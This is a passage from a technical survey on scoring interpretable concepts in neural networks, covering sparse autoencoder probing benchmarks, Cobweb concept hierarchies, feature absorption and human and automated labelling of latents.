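Board reconstruction tests known properties on new instances, but in the published formula the cut-off is whichever value works best on each test position. For coverage, Karvonen and colleagues describe no separate test games, so they may have chosen the latent and cut-off on the same positions they scored. The table also gives the best result from more than 500 autoencoders for each game, which makes the figures a little optimistic. Correcting for this would widen the gap between the autoencoders and the supervised probes, which score near 1.

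### Sparse probing in SAEBench

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test suite for language models, applied eight tests to over 200 sparse autoencoders of seven designs. One test, sparse probing, measures how well latents predict known properties of new texts. It uses 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising the language of a document or a person's profession from a biography. The tester averages each latent over the tokens of a text, uses 4,000 texts to train a probe on the latents that differ most between the two classes, and scores the probe on 1,000 other texts.

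All the autoencoders did clearly better than single coordinates of the activation, which reached an accuracy of about 0.65 at a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Chanin measured an accuracy of 0.722 with one latent and 0.852 with five for a public autoencoder on the same layer. But Karvonen and colleagues report that the autoencoders' scores fell in a narrow range across designs, dictionary sizes and degrees of sparsity, so the test did little to distinguish between them.

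Matryoshka autoencoders did best when between 40 and 200 latents were active per token. With more than 200, the original design had the highest single-latent scores of all. People usually prefer sparser codes because they are easier to interpret, so the dictionary with the best probing scores isn't necessarily the most useful. The rankings also changed between Gemma and the much smaller Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller network, which they think represents things like professions less well. If they are right, a low score can come from the network rather than from the method that found the concepts.

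### Latents against ordinary probes

Predicting better than single coordinates is a modest achievement, because anyone with labels can train a probe on the whole activation. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tests whether latents offer anything to someone who can already do this. It uses 113 datasets, covering tasks from spotting front-page headlines to judging grammar, mainly on Gemma-2-9B.

The latents cannot contain more information about the property than the activation they are computed from. They might still make the property easier to learn from little or poor data, because a few relevant latents leave less room for error than thousands of mixed coordinates. The study therefore tested the ordinary condition and four difficult ones: few training examples (as few as two), unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test examples that differ systematically from the training set.

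The study simulated a practitioner choosing among methods under ordinary conditions, with scarce data, and with unbalanced classes. The practitioner tried five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and nearest neighbours, kept the one that did best on validation examples, and scored it on test examples. The simulation then repeated this with probes on 16 or 128 latents added to the options. If latents help, the final score should rise. Under ordinary conditions, the practitioner chose a latent-based probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Scores didn't meaningfully improve with scarce data or unbalanced classes either. With wrong labels, validation scores are unreliable, so the study compared latent-based probes directly with ordinary logistic regression, which did better.

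This is strong evidence because the latents, the method and the final score each came from the appropriate part of the data. The study also explains an earlier, more favourable result from researchers at Anthropic, who had taken each latent's maximum over all the tokens of a text. Doing this raised the share of datasets on which latents beat ordinary probes from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent, but the ordinary probes were still using only the last token. When they were also given a suitable way to combine tokens, the latents' share fell to 8.7 per cent.

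The fourth condition exposed a weakness that tests on similar new instances miss. One latent had a 0.99 chance of ranking an English sentence containing the phrase "living room" above one without it. That chance fell to 0.64 on French translations of the sentences, because the latent wasn't active on the French phrase at all. The original score was accurate, but the latent represented an English expression rather than a kind of room.

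Flaws in the datasets affected other scores. One latent scored 0.82 at distinguishing text by ChatGPT from text by people, but it was active mainly on full stops. In that dataset, machine-written passages tended to end with a full stop and human ones with a space. Faulty labels lowered the score of a latent for ungrammatical text, which was only 0.76. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of those labels. On the disputed sentences, the single latent matched the vote better than an ordinary probe or a probe on 128 latents did.

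### Known concepts, random dictionaries and noise

In 2026, Chanin tested whether sparse probing measures what it is supposed to. He trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions. Each autoencoder had 4,096 latents, and the set covered five designs and seven levels of sparsity. He ranked them by probing accuracy and by how closely their directions matched the true ones.

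For properties defined by a single true direction, the rank correlation between probing accuracy and how well the dictionary had found the true directions was 0.70 with one latent and 0.76 with four (1 would mean identical rankings). For directions too rare for the autoencoders to have learnt, the correlation with one latent was 0.01, as it should be. Probing accuracy is therefore a reasonable guide to whether a dictionary has found the right directions, at least when activations are sums of directions. It was a worse guide to whether latents are active on exactly the right inputs (the correlation was 0.31 with one latent), partly because the probe can correct for a latent that is active too often.

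With 16 latents per probe, the test became too easy. Nearly every autoencoder scored above 0.99, even though the average similarity between the autoencoders' directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A group of latents can therefore score almost perfectly even when the individual latents have large errors.

The test is also unreliable for small differences. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three random seeds each. On SAEBench's original single-latent test, a different variant scored highest for each seed. A newer version with the 113 datasets from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* detected a small real difference. It is also less noisy, so a gap of 0.004 in single-latent accuracy is reliable, about a ninth of the gap required on the original test.

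*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the larger set of tasks carefully to compare a new type of autoencoder with a standard one on Pythia-160M, after matching the two closely for reconstruction and sparsity. With five latents per probe, the new type scored slightly lower in all ten repetitions, by between 0.001 and 0.007. This consistency isn't decisive, because the repetitions used the same tasks and changed only the probes' random seed. When the paper sorted the 113 tasks into 60 families, the new type did better on 29 and no better on the other 31. It is reasonable to conclude that the new type brought no gain, but a comparison of one pair of autoencoders supports little more than that.

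*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) made a more damaging comparison by freezing either the encoder or the decoder at random values and training the rest. On probes with five latents, these autoencoders came within 3 to 8 per cent of fully trained ones. The untrained chess network gave a very different result, but the two baselines test different things. Randomising the network removes the information from the activations, whereas randomising the encoder or decoder leaves the information there for the trained half and the probe to use. Together the results suggest that much of a good probing score comes from what the network has learnt, and only a small part from learning every direction in the dictionary.

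### Reconstruction and the gap to supervision

Methods that reconstruct activations better don't reliably predict properties better. In SAEBench, the original autoencoder design reconstructed activations worst but scored best on the single-latent probing test when many latents were active, while Matryoshka autoencoders had middling reconstruction and good probing scores. Clustered differences aren't trained to reconstruct anything, yet they had the lowest probe losses of all the unsupervised methods that Cornet and colleagues tried. *SynthSAEBench* reproduces the mismatch between reconstruction and probing on artificial data, where the true features are known, so poor labels can't be the whole explanation.

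Reconstruction and sparsity have some connection to property prediction. The board-game autoencoders with the best coverage also reconstructed well with few active latents. But dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on reconstruction and sparsity, while the larger ones recovered more of the board. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that denser codes made better probes, but denser codes also reconstruct better, so the effects of density and reconstruction can't be separated without fixing the number of active latents.

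The gap between discovered concepts and supervised probes depends on the property. It is small for ImageNet objects on DINOv2, where each object class could plausibly have its own direction. It is large for identifying the pieces on a board's squares when each property is predicted from a single latent, but much smaller when latents can be combined. On text, however, even probes that used 128 latents usually performed worse than ordinary probes. Neither SAEBench nor the 113-dataset study tested clustered differences, so only one set of experiments shows them outperforming autoencoders.

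### How many properties a concept predicts

These scores leave most of each dictionary unexamined. SAEBench has 35 tasks and uses one latent per task, so it can use at most 35 of 65,000 latents. Even the 527 sound classes can involve at most 9 per cent of 6,144 concepts. The scores also don't measure how many properties each chosen latent predicts.

Board reconstruction comes closest to measuring breadth. Its first step lists every property that a latent predicts with high precision, and Karvonen and colleagues note that a latent for a common arrangement of pieces will predict several. They use the lists to rebuild the board but don't report the lists' lengths. A count of the properties on each list would also need to be corrected for base rates, because most chess pieces are still on their starting squares early in a game, and a latent that only detected the opening would predict dozens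 of properties.

An older method starts from the concepts but predicts them from properties. *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* (2022) clusters the activations of image networks with k-means, then trains a linear model to predict each image's cluster from a long list of attributes, such as objects, scenes, materials and textures. It scores the model on held-out images. The method ranked image networks differently from existing measures. Every cluster counts towards the score, so useless ones lower it. But a cluster that matches a single attribute perfectly is as easy to predict as one that matches ten, so the score still doesn't separate a narrow concept from one with many shared properties, the kind Mill had in mind.

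## Scoring a hierarchy of concepts

Probe loss and category utility score concepts one at a time or as a flat set, but concepts also differ in generality. In a tree that puts robins under birds and birds under animals, each step down should let someone predict more about an input, and whatever is true of a general concept should stay true of the specific concepts under it. A tester can measure both. Cobweb is a useful starting point because researchers have used its trees to predict missing attributes since 1987.

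### How Cobweb builds a tree

Cobweb takes in items one at a time. Each node of its tree stores how often every attribute value occurs among the items below it. A new item starts at the root, and Cobweb compares four ways of fitting it in among the root's children:

- **Add** the item to the child that suits it best.
- **Create** a new child for this item alone.
- **Merge** the two best-suited children and put the item in the result.
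- **Split** the best-suited child, which removes that node and moves its own children up a level.

Cobweb carries out whichever option gives the children the highest category utility, then repeats the comparison one level down. If the item reaches a node that holds a single stored case, Cobweb gives that node two children, one for the old case and one for the new.

Suppose the root has two children, one containing the robin and sparrow and the other the trout and salmon. The attributes are feathers, a beak and flight, and the next animal is the penguin.

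| Option | Category utility |
|---|---|
| Add the penguin to the birds | 0.587 |
| Create a new child | 0.480 |
| Add the penguin to the fish | 0.453 |
| Split the birds, then place the penguin as well as possible | 0.413 |
| Merge the birds and fish | 0 |

Cobweb adds the penguin to the bird node, where the best option is to make it a new child alongside the robin and the sparrow. If the eagle comes next, Cobweb also adds it to the bird node, but the best option there is to merge the robin and the sparrow and add the eagle to them. This scores 0.188, compared with 0.125 for adding the eagle to the robin alone. The birds are now divided into three that fly and one that doesn't, although Cobweb wasn't told to look for that division.

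Cobweb can build a different tree if examples arrive in a different order. Singaravadivelan and Langley point out that merging and splitting reduce this effect because they let Cobweb revise groups it formed too early.

### Predicting from one node or from many

To predict a missing attribute, Cobweb sorts the incomplete item down the tree without changing any counts, then reads the attribute's rate from a node on the path. The node could be the leaf, which usually holds one stored case, or a more general node above it. One candidate is the node at the basic level, the middle level of generality that people use by default. This is the node on the path with the highest one-sided category utility, which here counts absent features as well as present ones.

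For the eight animals, with feathers and flight as the attributes, "bird" scores 0.297, "flying bird" 0.363 and any single animal 0.121. The basic level is therefore "flying bird" for a robin and "bird" for a penguin, which is why Wang and colleagues describe it as a frontier across the hierarchy that can lie at different depths in different branches. Predicting from the basic level can mislead. Only one bird in four swims, so someone predicting from the "bird" node would guess that a penguin doesn't. The penguin leaf gives the right answer, but it is based on only one case.

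Lian and colleagues avoid choosing a single node. Their program, Cobweb/4L, starts at the root and keeps a list of candidate nodes. It repeatedly takes the candidate with the highest collocation, s(c) = P(c | x) P(x | c), where x is the known part of the item, and adds that node's children to the list. After a set number of nodes, it averages their predictions with the weights

weight(c) = e^−s(c) / Σ e^−s(c′)

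The minus sign gives better-matching nodes slightly less weight, so it is probably a slip. The sign makes little difference, because s(c) lies between 0 and 1 and no node can have more than about 2.7 times the weight of another. With the formula as printed, the prediction is close to a plain average, so most of the benefit must come from the choice of nodes.

Lian and colleagues trained the program on about 5 million examples from a collection of stories. Each example contained a word and up to ten words on either side, with nearer words counting for more. The test had 1,040 sentences, each with one word missing and five words to choose from, so random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

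| Source of the prediction | Accuracy at the end of training |
|---|---|
| Leaf | 18.8% |
| Basic-level node | 23.6% |
| Mix of 1,000 nodes | 35.1% |
| Mix of 3,000 nodes | 38.1% |
| Word2Vec | 34.3% |
| BERT | 31.3% |

With 1,040 sentences, the sampling error near chance is about 1.2 percentage points, so the leaf did no better than guessing and the basic level only a little better. A leaf for one example contains very few words, often none of the five options, whereas the mix includes the root, which has counts for every word in the training text. These missing words explain why single nodes fail here but can work for animals, where every stored case has a value for every attribute. Several earlier studies of Cobweb found that leaves did better than basic-level nodes.

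The comparison with other models is less informative. Word2Vec, an older method for learning word representations, trained on the same examples as Cobweb/4L. BERT trained on three times as much text, but for only one pass, and it normally trains on billions of words. Lian and colleagues call their results preliminary, and each comes from a single training run.

### Trees built from raw data and from embeddings

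Cobweb/4L works on word counts, so its success doesn't show that a similar tree would suit a network's activations. The image version, Cobweb/4V, works on raw pixels and class labels. Barari and colleagues used it to test whether restructuring the tree by merging and splitting nodes helps. They trained it on handwritten digits, clothing, everyday objects and medical scans, in ten batches, and compared it with a version that couldn't restructure and had a fixed depth and number of branches. The fixed tree was consistently less accurate at predicting the labels of test images, but its accuracy also declined only gradually as new batches arrived. Restructuring therefore improved accuracy but wasn't the main reason Cobweb/4V retained what it had learnt.

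*CobwebTM* (Singaravadivelan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the case of interest by building a tree from neural embeddings. Each embedding is a list of 1,024 numbers that the language model RoBERTa produces for a whole document. Each node summarises these numbers by their mean and spread, as Cobweb/4V does with pixels.

To score the tree, Singaravadivelan and colleagues list the most characteristic words of each node and check how often pairs of words occur in the same texts. For words v and w, the measure is

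NPMI = log [ P(v, w) / (P(v) P(w)) ] / −log P(v, w)

The score for a pair of words is positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict. Parent–child coherence is the average score over pairs with one word from the parent and one from the child, leaving out words that appear in both lists. On messages from 20 internet discussion groups, CobwebTM scored 0.141 and the best rival 0.091. On a collection of technical questions, the scores were 0.073 and 0.041. According to the paper's text, CobwebTM scored highest on all three collections, but in the results table it is second on news stories, with 0.027 against 0.031.

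This is evidence that Cobweb can find related topics at several levels of a neural embedding space. It doesn't test property prediction, because two words can occur together often even if knowing the topic doesn't help predict a new fact about a document.

### Measuring the gain at each level

Property prediction can score the same kind of tree one level at a time. At each level, the tester averages the entropy of a held-out property over the nodes, weighted by their size, to find how much uncertainty remains. If a branch has already ended, its last node stays in the average. For the eight animals, the results in bits are:

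| Property | All animals | Birds / fish | Flying birds / penguin / fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feathers | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0.954 | 0.406 | 0 |
| Large | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.844 |

The division into birds and fish removes 0.549 bits of uncertainty about swimming, and separating the penguin removes the remaining 0.406. The upper division alone predicts which animals have feathers. The tree barely helps predict size, and the small improvement at the last step comes from giving one large animal its own node.

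The zero for swimming is also partly due to the penguin having its own node. Separating one of the four birds at random would give zero one time in four. On the original items, the deepest level always scores at least as well as the other levels.

Testing on new items removes this advantage. In the earlier test with the eagle and the eel as new animals, the groups of birds and fish gave a gain of 0.517 bits per animal, and single-animal categories gave at most 0.462. A middle level, where the eagle joins the robin and sparrow as a flying bird, gives 0.678 bits, so it is the best level for this property. But a more specific node helps only if the new item is assigned to the right one. If the eagle's activation were closer to the penguin's, the gain at the middle level would be only 0.093 bits.

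The inheritance test checks whether the properties of a parent concept also hold for its children. In a tree that divides its items into separate groups, the test always passes on the original items, because each child contains only items from its parent. If all the birds have feathers, so does every group of birds. The test can fail on new items. It can also fail when the concepts are latents of a sparse autoencoder, because a child latent may activate on some inputs where its parent does not.

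A tester could list the held-out properties that at least 95 per cent of the parent's test inputs have, then count how many of those properties reach the same rate in each child. Less common properties need different treatment, because an exception can be a good reason to have a separate node. Most birds don't swim, for example, but penguins do. The tester also has to measure the gain in prediction, since a child that merely duplicates its parent inherits every property without improving prediction.

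### Hierarchies of sparse autoencoder latents

Most sparse autoencoders produce a list of latents without saying which are more general. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, set out requirements for arranging the latents in a hierarchy and measured how well current designs meet them. They start by asking that each concept be interpretable. As a rough check, they use the similarity of the images on which a latent f is active,

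s(f) = Σ ã(x) ã(y) sim(x, y) / Σ ã(x) ã(y)

where the sums cover pairs of images x and y, ã is the latent's activation rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and sim is the cosine similarity of the two images' embeddings. The other requirements concern the relation between a parent p and its children c.

| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| The child is more specific | 1 if s(p) < s(c), otherwise 0 |
| Siblings are similar | Average cosine similarity between the children's typical image embeddings |
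| An active child implies an active parent | P(p active, given c active) |
| The parent is at least as strong as the child | P(a_p ≥ a_c, given both active) |
| Parents usually appear with a child | P(at least one child active, given p active) |
| Parent and child strengths rise together | Rank correlation of a_p with the strongest child's value, when at least one child is active |

Here a_p and a_c are activation values. Grandien and colleagues calculate each measure for single latents, pairs or families, then average over the hierarchy.

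The experiment compared six types of autoencoder, including an ordinary TopK design and two Matryoshka designs. The first Matryoshka design uses the usual nested dictionaries, while the second rebuilds the activation with increasing numbers of active latents, from 64 to all 6,144. EWG-SAE applies different sparsity penalties to separate groups of latents. MP-SAE picks latents one at a time, each to account for what the previous ones left over. H-SAE has an explicit tree, with 361 general latents and 16 specific ones under each.

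The activations came from three networks that process images: CLIP, DINOv2 and Google's Gemma-4 E2B. For CLIP and DINOv2, Grandien and colleagues used 500,000 images to build each hierarchy and a separate 500,000 to score it. Gemma-4 gives 280 activations per image, so they used 50,000 images for building and 70,000 for scoring.

H-SAE already has a hierarchy. For the other types, Grandien and colleagues linked p to c if

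Σ a_c(x) over images where both are active / Σ a_c(x) over images where c is active

was at least 0.9. They removed small isolated families and latents with hundreds of children, and dropped any direct link that merely repeated a longer path. The hierarchies for CLIP, averaged over three seeds, had these sizes:

| Autoencoder | Latents in the hierarchy | Latents at depth three or more |
|---|---|---|
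| TopK | 2,120 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| MP-SAE | 0 | 0 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 0 |

Most of the hierarchies had only two levels. The exception was the Matryoshka design with nested sparsity, which also had the most latents at depth three or more on DINOv2 (315) and Gemma-4 (588). Its parents and children were active together more often than those of the TopK design. However, the depth of its hierarchy was partly repetition. On CLIP, about 1,700 of its latents had a sibling that was active with them on more than half of the images where either was active. Specificity increased clearly between the first and second levels but changed little below that.

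H-SAE had the largest hierarchy, but its abstractness scores were near zero, meaning that its parent latents nearly always scored as more specific than their children. In the example images, one parent latent was active on kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection with rooms, and the images for one child had nothing obvious in common. A latent that is active on unrelated images has a low similarity score, so it counts as highly abstract. H-SAE's near-zero scores are therefore evidence of poor child latents more than of a reversed hierarchy. The same flaw could benefit another autoencoder, because an incoherent parent above a coherent child would get the maximum score.

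All these measures use co-activation or similarity between embeddings, and none uses outside properties. In the Matryoshka hierarchy with nested sparsity, a latent for angels was placed under one for birds, presumably because both have wings and feathers. The two latents could meet every numerical requirement. A list of properties that included "lays eggs" would show the error, since this is true of birds but not angels. CLIP embeddings can also be similar because of a shared word, as when swimming pools and billiard tables are both placed under "pool".

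### How absorption distorts property rates

Sparse autoencoders systematically violate the requirement that an active child imply an active parent. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, traced this failure to the pressure for sparsity. Suppose a network represents an elephant as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "animal" and one for "elephant". An autoencoder could use one latent for each direction. It could also learn a single latent for the combined direction and leave the animal latent inactive on elephants, which is called hard absorption. Both solutions reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the first has two active latents whose values add up to 2, while the second has one with a value of √2 (about 1.41), so training favours the second.

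Chanin and colleagues demonstrated absorption with artificial activations built from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature could occur only together with another, the latent for the more general feature stopped responding whenever the specific one was present. In a real autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, a latent for words beginning with "s" was inactive on "short", while a latent for the word "short" was active. The "short" latent had taken over the first-letter information, because switching it off no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the first letter once they had removed the part of its direction that represented the initial "s". They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and concluded that changing the size or sparsity is unlikely to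 be enough to remove it.

Absorption makes the property rates for a general latent wrong for the concept as a whole, though they are still accurate for the images on which the latent is active. Suppose a collection has 1,000 images of animals, of which 100 show elephants and 50 show other animals that also weigh more than a tonne. An animal latent that is active on all 1,000 would give a rate of 15 per cent for weighing more than a tonne. If the latent is inactive on elephants, the rate is 50 in 900, or 5.6 per cent. The rate for having a trunk falls from at least 10 per cent to nearly zero.

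The error also affects properties that every animal has. If a property belongs to all the animals in the collection and to nothing else, the complete latent has a two-sided gain of 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 1² = 0.18. Without the elephants, the gain falls to 0.16, and a tester who saw only this small drop would probably not suspect that an entire species was missing.

Grandien and colleagues' method for building hierarchies can hide this problem. If the animal latent is never active on elephants, the 0.9 threshold prevents a link between the two latents, and the missing link doesn't lower the average score of the remaining links. One remedy for property tests is to pool the images from the parent latent and any latents that have absorbed part of it, which restores the correct 15 per cent in this example. The tester has to identify those latents without using the held-out property, perhaps by looking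 for more specific latents whose decoder directions contain part of the parent's direction.

Grandien and colleagues identified soft absorption, in which parent and child are both active but the parent gets weaker as the child gets stronger. Suppose the animal latent has a value of 3 on most animals but only 1 on the 60 clearest pictures of elephants. With a cut-off at zero, the rate for weighing more than a tonne is still 15 per cent. Someone might raise the cut-off to 2 to get cleaner examples, but this would lose those 60 pictures and reduce the rate to 90 in 940, or 9.6 per cent. On average, parent and child values rose together in every type of autoencoder for which Grandien and colleagues could build a hierarchy, but each type had many families in which the two moved in opposite directions. The Matryoshka designs reduced hard absorption but did not eliminate soft absorption.

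### Comparison with a known taxonomy

If the correct tree is already known, a tester can compare the discovered tree with it. Grandien and colleagues used a known taxonomy to check their measures. They treated each ImageNet class as a perfect latent, active on its own images and no others, and found that the child was more specific than the parent in 94 per cent of parent-child pairs. The measure therefore works when every concept is coherent, but this check doesn't cover cases where some concepts are noise.

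In *Digging Deeper*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) compared discovered concepts directly with known ones. They gave a network labels for general concepts only, then trained a two-level sparse autoencoder on its internal representations. In one synthetic collection of kitchen images, the withheld labels were for ingredients, such as apples, and varieties, such as red apples. They matched each withheld label to the discovered concept that predicted it best, trained a second network on the discovered concepts, and tested that network's predictions on new images. Its average ROC-AUC was 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for varieties. ROC-AUC is the chance of ranking an image with the property above one without it, which is 0.5 for random ranking.

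These scores show that a method can recover two further levels from general labels, but they are somewhat selective because Hill and colleagues required a ROC-AUC above 0.7 for a match and excluded discovered concepts that had none. Still, most of the varieties had a match in every run. The method also started with supplied labels, which a fully unsupervised method would not have.

A latent can also score highly on a specific property by detecting only its parent concept. Suppose 60 of 1,000 images contain apples, 20 of them red. A latent that responds equally to all apples has a ROC-AUC of 0.98 for "red apple", because it ranks red apples above the 940 images without apples. Among the apples alone, it scores 0.5. A tester should therefore score each specific property only on examples of its parent concept.

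Scoring a tree of concepts against a taxonomy adds outside knowledge that co-activation lacks, but it rewards only one arrangement of the concepts. A tree that grouped animals by habitat would score poorly against a zoological taxonomy, even if it predicted diet and behaviour well. That tree could score well on property prediction if the list of properties included diet and behaviour.

### Categories that cut across a tree

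The choice of attributes can easily change the tree. When the attributes are feathers, beaks and flight, Cobweb adds the penguin to the birds with a score of 0.587. If swimming replaces the beak, it adds the penguin to the fish with the same score. Both groups support useful predictions, but a strict tree can put the penguin in only one.

The psychologist James McClelland, with Zahra Sadeghi and Andrew Saxe, has objected that a single tree can't represent such cross-cutting structure. For example, a tree that divides animals into birds and fish, and then divides each group by size, has separate nodes for large birds and large fish but none for large animals. A property that large animals share must then be learned twice. A tree needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves to represent every combination of ten independent yes-or-no attributes, while ten overlapping concepts are enough to represent the attributes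 themselves. A low score at some level may therefore mean that a property follows a different division, not that the concepts are poor.

One response is to let a concept have several parents. Grandien and colleagues use such a graph, where "penguin" could come under both "bird" and "swimmer". In their Matryoshka hierarchy with nested sparsity for CLIP, latents below the top level had about two parents on average. Some of those parents may be near-duplicates, so the average doesn't measure how much the graph's categories cut across each other. Concepts at the same level can now overlap, so the tester has to replace the level-by-level score with another measure, such as how much each child improves prediction over all its parents combined.

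Concept lattices offer a more systematic reply. In a lattice, each concept pairs a set of items with a set of attributes. The attributes are all those that the items share, and the items are all those that have the attributes. With feathers, flight and swimming, the eight animals produce these concepts:

| Shared attributes | Animals |
|---|---|
| None | All eight |
| Feathers | Robin, sparrow, eagle, penguin |
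| Swimming | Penguin, trout, salmon, shark, eel |
| Feathers and flight | Robin, sparrow, eagle |
| Feathers and swimming | Penguin |
| All three | None |

The penguin now belongs to both broader groups, and anything true of all swimmers is true of it. But the definition is so strict that a single mistaken entry can create or remove a concept. The lattice can also get very large, since n attributes can produce up to 2ⁿ concepts. Finally, any property used to build the lattice can't serve as a held-out test. A tester could avoid this last problem by using latents as the attributes, each either active or inactive on an input, and keeping the outside properties for the test.

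## How people and language models label features

Property tests require someone to compile a list of properties. Most researchers instead judge a latent (often called a "feature" in papers in this area) or a neuron by describing the inputs that activate it and checking how well the description fits them. People first did this by hand, but since 2023 language models have taken over much of the work.

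### Labelling by hand

Annotators typically see the texts or images that activate a unit most strongly, name the unit, and rate how well the examples fit together. For clusters of words found in BERT, Dalvi and colleagues showed three annotators the words in each cluster, with more frequent words in larger type, and the sentences the words came from. The annotators decided whether the cluster was meaningful and, if so, named it from a list of labels that grew as they worked. A cluster could get several labels. For example, a cluster of German footballers' first names, all at the start of a sentence, would get separate labels for Germany, football, first names and position in the sentence.

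The annotators looked at 279 randomly chosen clusters out of the 1,000 from BERT's last layer and judged 243 of them (87 per cent) meaningful. They produced 174 different labels, 152 of which concerned meaning. Dalvi and colleagues say that annotation was too expensive to repeat for the other layers, though they give no figure. For those layers, they matched a cluster to an existing category if 90 per cent of its tokens belonged to that category. On the last layer, this rule matched only 30 per cent of clusters to a part of speech and 23 per cent to a pattern of capital letters. The annotators could also name groups that standard lists don't include, such as American rock musicians.

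To measure agreement, Dalvi and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The correction matters here. Two people who each said "meaningful" at random 87 per cent of the time would agree on about 78 per cent of clusters. Actual agreement was 92 per cent, and the published kappa is 0.61. For the question of whether two sibling clusters could merge into a meaningful group, it is 0.64. By convention these values count as substantial, but they compare each annotator with the final label, which came from a step that resolved their disagreements. Comparing the annotators with one another would probably give lower values. Kappa also covers only the yes-or-no answers, so it doesn't show whether two people would give a cluster the same name.

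In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) rated latents and neurons from a small language model. A neuron that mixes several concepts can seem to respond to only one when it is most active, so they divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and sampled examples from all of them. One of the paper's authors, who didn't know which units were latents and which were neurons, rated each unit on a 14-point scale. The scale gave up to 3 points for confidence in the interpretation, 5 for how well the active tokens fitted it, 3 for how well it fitted the next words the unit made more likely, and 3 for how specific it was.

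The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, so the rater couldn't form a hypothesis for a typical neuron. Small errors of judgement can't explain a difference this large, but agreement between raters can't be measured with only one rater. Scoring was also slow, and the rater covered 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons, while the autoencoder had 4,096 latents.

### Simulating activations from a description

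In automated interpretation, a language model both describes features and scores the descriptions. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to label neurons in the older GPT-2 in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023).

1. **Explain.** GPT-4 reads excerpts of text with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short description of what activates it. According to Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, the excerpts came from the 20 that activated the neuron most, out of 50,000.
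2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 reads the description and some excerpts without their activations, and predicts the activation on each token.
3. **Compare.** The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations,

r = (1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / (σ_a σ_s)

where aᵢ is the real activation on token i, sᵢ is the simulated one, ā and s̄ are their means, and σ_a and σ_s are their standard deviations.

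OpenAI released descriptions and scores for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 of them, about 0.3 per cent, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. A low score is hard to interpret, because the neuron may mix several concepts, the description may be bad, or the simulator may make poor predictions from a good description. Bad descriptions were certainly part of the problem, since people wrote better ones than GPT-4 did, and scores rose when GPT-4 revised its descriptions after thinking of possible counterexamples. OpenAI also warned that even a high-scoring description might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

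Bricken and colleagues used the same approach on latents, with Anthropic's Claude 2 as the language model, but chose the examples differently. Claude wrote each description from 49 examples: ten from the strongest activations, 24 from the rest of the range, five from random text, and ten in which the tokens that most strongly activated the latent appeared in other contexts. In a new conversation, Claude then predicted activations, on a scale from 0 to 9, for 60 unseen examples of nine tokens each, 20 of which again showed those tokens in other contexts. The score was the rank correlation between the 540 predictions and the actual activations. Latents scored significantly higher than neurons.

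The choice of test examples strongly affects such scores. Most latents are active on fewer than one token in a thousand, so a test on random text would contain almost no activations to predict. Bricken and colleagues tried weighting the examples to match their frequency in ordinary text, but nearly all the weight then fell on examples where the latent was inactive. A description could do well by predicting zero almost everywhere, and even a small rate of false alarms greatly lowered its score. Many latents scored close to zero.

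Simulation is also expensive. Bricken and colleagues estimated that simulating 100,000 latents on a single text of 4,096 tokens would cost between $12,500 and $25,000 at 2023 prices, or 12.5 to 25 cents per latent.

### Detecting which texts activate a latent

Detection scoring replaces the simulated number for each token with a yes-or-no answer for each text. A judge model reads the description and a set of texts, only some of which activate the latent, and decides whether each text activates it. *Open Source Automated Interpretability*, from the research group EleutherAI, treats a description as a classifier, which should have high recall and high precision. Recall is the share of activating texts that match the description, and precision is the share of matching texts that activate the latent.

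EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" has perfect recall but low precision, because it also covers "bus stop". The description "'stop' after 'don't'" has high precision but low recall, because it misses "won't stop". EleutherAI argues that simulation scoring is biased towards recall, because a simulator that marks every "stop" can still get a high correlation.

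Detection scores also depend on how the test texts are sampled. Suppose a latent is active in one text in a thousand, and its description fits all of those texts and 1 per cent of the others. If half of the test texts activate the latent, the description's precision is 99 per cent. On ordinary text it is only 9 per cent, because false alarms outnumber real cases by about ten to one.

### From description to activation

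Simulation and detection both make predictions about new texts, so they are tests on held-out instances. But they start from the description and predict the activation, whereas a property test starts from the concept and predicts facts about its members. In terms of probabilities, a label score depends on

P(latent active | description fits) and P(description fits | latent active)

and a property score on

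P(held-out property | latent active)

The second label probability has the same form as a property score, but its property is the description itself, which someone wrote to fit the latent.

This reversal also changes the names of the measures. In the board-game tests, the latent predicted the property, so its precision was the share of active positions that had the property. When the description predicts the latent instead, that same share is the description's recall.

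A latent for Linnaeus's class of plants with five stamens and one pistil would get a high label score because its description is easy to apply, even though membership in the class predicts little else about a plant.

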